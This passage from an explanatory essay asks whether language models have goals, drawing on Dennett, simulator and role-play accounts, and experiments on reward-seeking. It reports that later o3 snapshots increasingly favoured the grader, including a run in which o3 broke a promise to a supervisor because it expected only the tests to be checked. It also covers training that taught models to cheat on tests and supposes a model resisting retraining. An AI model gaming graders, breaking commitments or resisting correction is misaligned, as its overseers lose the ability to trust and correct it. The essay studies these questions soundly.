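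They then applied the method to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader more, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Choices between the other parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but small and uncertain on some longer tasks.

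A similar experiment made a model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
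| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

(The last column applies the formula above to the published percentages.) A test about falsifying regulatory reports showed the same pattern. In a run the researchers chose as an example, the late snapshot recalled that leadership counts any broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke its promise.

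This is better evidence of a goal than a single run of the vending business. The two copies got identical prompts, so the difference in their behaviour came from what they believed would earn approval. A model with a fixed habit of lying, or of writing loops, would not have changed its behaviour this way. But the experiment can't show why the model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid retraining, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. It might even be imitating an AI that games its tests, a character it could have learned from its training text.

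Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. When models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat on tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues also cite work in which Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader during training. The alteration changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The grid study lacks this kind of causal evidence.

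*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December post by vigji (2026), tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Its training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the model may have made less use of what it learned from the documents.

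A model can earn high rewards without representing its grader, so reward-seeking is not an inevitable result of this training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments.

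Variety in the training tasks could affect which habits a model learns, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each task-specific trick gets only ten, but a habit of working out what the grader will check can get practice in all 1,000. This practice strengthens the habit only if the habit raises the reward and what the model learns about one grader helps with the next.

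### Is a useful description enough?

MacDermott and colleagues based their measure on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do: apply physics, rely on what it was designed to do, or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. People playing against a strong chess program use the third method. They assume that it wants to win and look for its best move, because tracing its code would be impractical.

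For Dennett, a system that people can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. This doesn't make everything an agent. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that physics doesn't predict just as easily. A coding assistant is much more like the chess program. Someone who knows that it is trying to make a test pass can predict much of what it will do over the next fifty steps, but would learn very little from inspecting its parameters.

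Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply a related view, interpretationism, to a chatbot in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* Interpretationists hold that a system's beliefs and desires are the ones that make the best sense of its behaviour. The claim that a pretrained model wants to predict text fits everything it does, but predicts almost nothing about its behaviour until somebody specifies which text. The claim that a chatbot wants to help the user predicts a lot about what it will do, across thousands of subjects. Those predictions are sometimes wrong, which counts in the claim's favour because a claim about goals should be able to fail.

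Others attribute the goals to a writer the model has inferred, rather than to the model itself. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) notes that training text comes from many writers with incompatible beliefs and aims, which no single agent could share. But a model can predict how a particular text continues more easily if it has inferred what the writer believes and wants. Andreas argues that language models sometimes do this, and that the inferred aims then shape the text much as a writer's real aims would. On this account, a different text would lead the model to infer a different writer, with different aims.

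The pseudonymous writer janus made a similar distinction in *Simulators* (2022). janus compares a model trained by prediction to the laws of physics, which determine how a scene develops but have no preference about how it turns out. The characters in the scene can have goals, and the same model can produce characters who want opposite things.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) developed the idea in *Role Play with Large Language Models*. They consider a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user gives up and has the chatbot generate its last answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. They suggest that many characters are likewise possible at any moment in a conversation, which gradually narrows them down. They warn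 that a chatbot playing a character fighting for survival can still do real damage if it has access to email or money.

The twenty-questions example fits a reasoning model less well, because such a model can write "the object is a teapot" in its chain of thought before the first question. If the harness keeps that text in context, every later answer can depend on it.

Patrick Butlin's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. On this account, unlike Dennett's, a system's training matters to whether it is an agent. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile covering goal-directedness,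 autonomy, direct influence on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A coding assistant that works for a week has more direct influence and plans further ahead than a chatbot, even if it is no better at acting for reasons.

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Luciano Floridi describes AI as separating successful action from intelligence. On that view, an assistant that repairs a program is an agent of a sort, but it acts without understanding or intention. Everitt and colleagues leave open the more radical possibility that language models are not best understood as agents at all.

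Some of this disagreement may come from using words that evolved to describe people. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the current vocabulary probably holds back research, and proposes describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence the model's actions. Reward-seeking, for example, could be a pattern that is strong when o3 writes code that an automatic test will check and weak when it chats. Researchers could study when the pattern is active without first deciding whether o3 wants reward.

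### It only predicts text

Language models are pretrained to predict the next word, but it doesn't follow that prediction is all the trained model does, as people who deny that these systems are real agents often say. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, and it produced animals that want food and company. If Andreas is right, training for prediction produces at least temporary representations of goals, because they help the model predict people. The 2021 Stanford report similarly suggested that goal-directed behaviour might emerge without anyone optimising for it.

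Reinforcement learning has also made the premise out of date, because it trains models on scores for their results. A defender of janus's picture can reply that this training just makes one character much more likely than the others, which is possible because it starts from a model that can already produce many characters. But a character that appears whatever the prompt says is hard to distinguish from a trait of the model. The o3 results show movement toward such a character, with large differences between tasks.

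### Its goals come from the prompt

A model will argue for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next, depending on who is asking. A person who changed aims so easily would seem to have none. The best reply is that the model may have a more stable goal, such as being helpful or getting a high score, that explains why it takes up each user's request. The instructions would then only fill in the details, just as a taxi driver who wants the fare goes wherever the passenger says.

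The experiments on o3 test this directly, because the researchers held the prompt fixed and still found a preference. Reward training has therefore weakened the premise that all of a model's goals come from the prompt, but the model still depends on the prompt. Everitt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built worse towers after reading "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", so a prompt can change how hard a model tries as well as what it tries to do. People also try less hard when they hear that their work is pointless, but a stranger can't usually talk them out of their main aims with one sentence. Further experiments could measure how far a prompt can override a model's standing aims.

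### It has no lasting memory or identity

Pursuing a goal doesn't seem to require lasting memory. A person with severe amnesia can still make a cup of tea, and with a good notebook can manage much longer projects. Some critics conclude that nothing in the model behind a coding assistant lasts long enough to have a goal, because its parameters are the same after a task as before it and it rereads the whole record at every step. But harnesses keep that record for the model, much as a notebook does for the person with amnesia, and the best systems now complete some software tasks that take people a week.

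This reply raises the problem of what has the goal. Suppose an engineer replaces Claude with GPT halfway through a project, and the new model reads the notes and continues the work. The goal seems to belong to the whole system, since it persists when the model is replaced, much as a company's plans survive a change of staff. The roughly 10,000 agents that worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could also count as either one agent or thousands, since the proof would be the same either way.

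Long-running harnesses address most of the argument from memory but not the argument from identity, because anyone who can edit the system's notes can also change what it goes on to pursue. This is not true of a person's memories.

### Nothing is at stake for it

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde require an agent to be an individual that acts according to its own norms. For living things, these norms come from the need to stay alive. An animal that fails to find food, for example, dies. A model has no such need at stake when it loses all its money on Vending-Bench.

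The use of reinforcement learning is not good evidence that a model has something to gain or lose. A low reward makes some outputs less likely in future, but nothing about the procedure shows that this is bad for the model. Models also usually receive no reward after training.

A better reply is that having something at stake matters for whether a thing can be harmed, not for whether it pursues a goal. People work for things that do nothing for their survival, such as planting trees that will mature after they die. Defenders of the argument can answer that these people still care about the trees, and that their capacity to care came from being alive. It is hard to see what evidence would change either side's mind. If a model began protecting itself from retraining, it would be acting as though it had something to lose, but it could also be imitating the many stories in its training data about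 people and machines that protect themselves.

### Disagreements that behaviour cannot settle

Researchers could answer many of the open questions here. They can test whether a preference persists across prompts and tasks, whether it shifts when the model's beliefs do, and whether changing an internal representation changes what the model does. Each result would make some accounts less plausible. For example, if a system kept following its grader in every role that users gave it, it would be much harder to attribute that tendency to just one of the many characters it can play.

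If a future system passed all of these tests, Dennett would have no reason left to doubt that it has goals. Someone who thinks a goal is an internal state that guides action would need the experiments on both its behaviour and its internals, and might be satisfied by them together. Someone who thinks agency requires a living body or conscious experience would not be satisfied, because the tests don't measure those things.

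Behavioural evidence is similarly limited in showing what a goal belongs to. Watching an assistant repair a program can show that its behaviour is directed at making a test pass, and swapping the model or rewriting the notes can show which parts the behaviour depends on. But people who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether the goal belongs to the model, the character it plays or the whole system, and running the assistant again would not help them decide.
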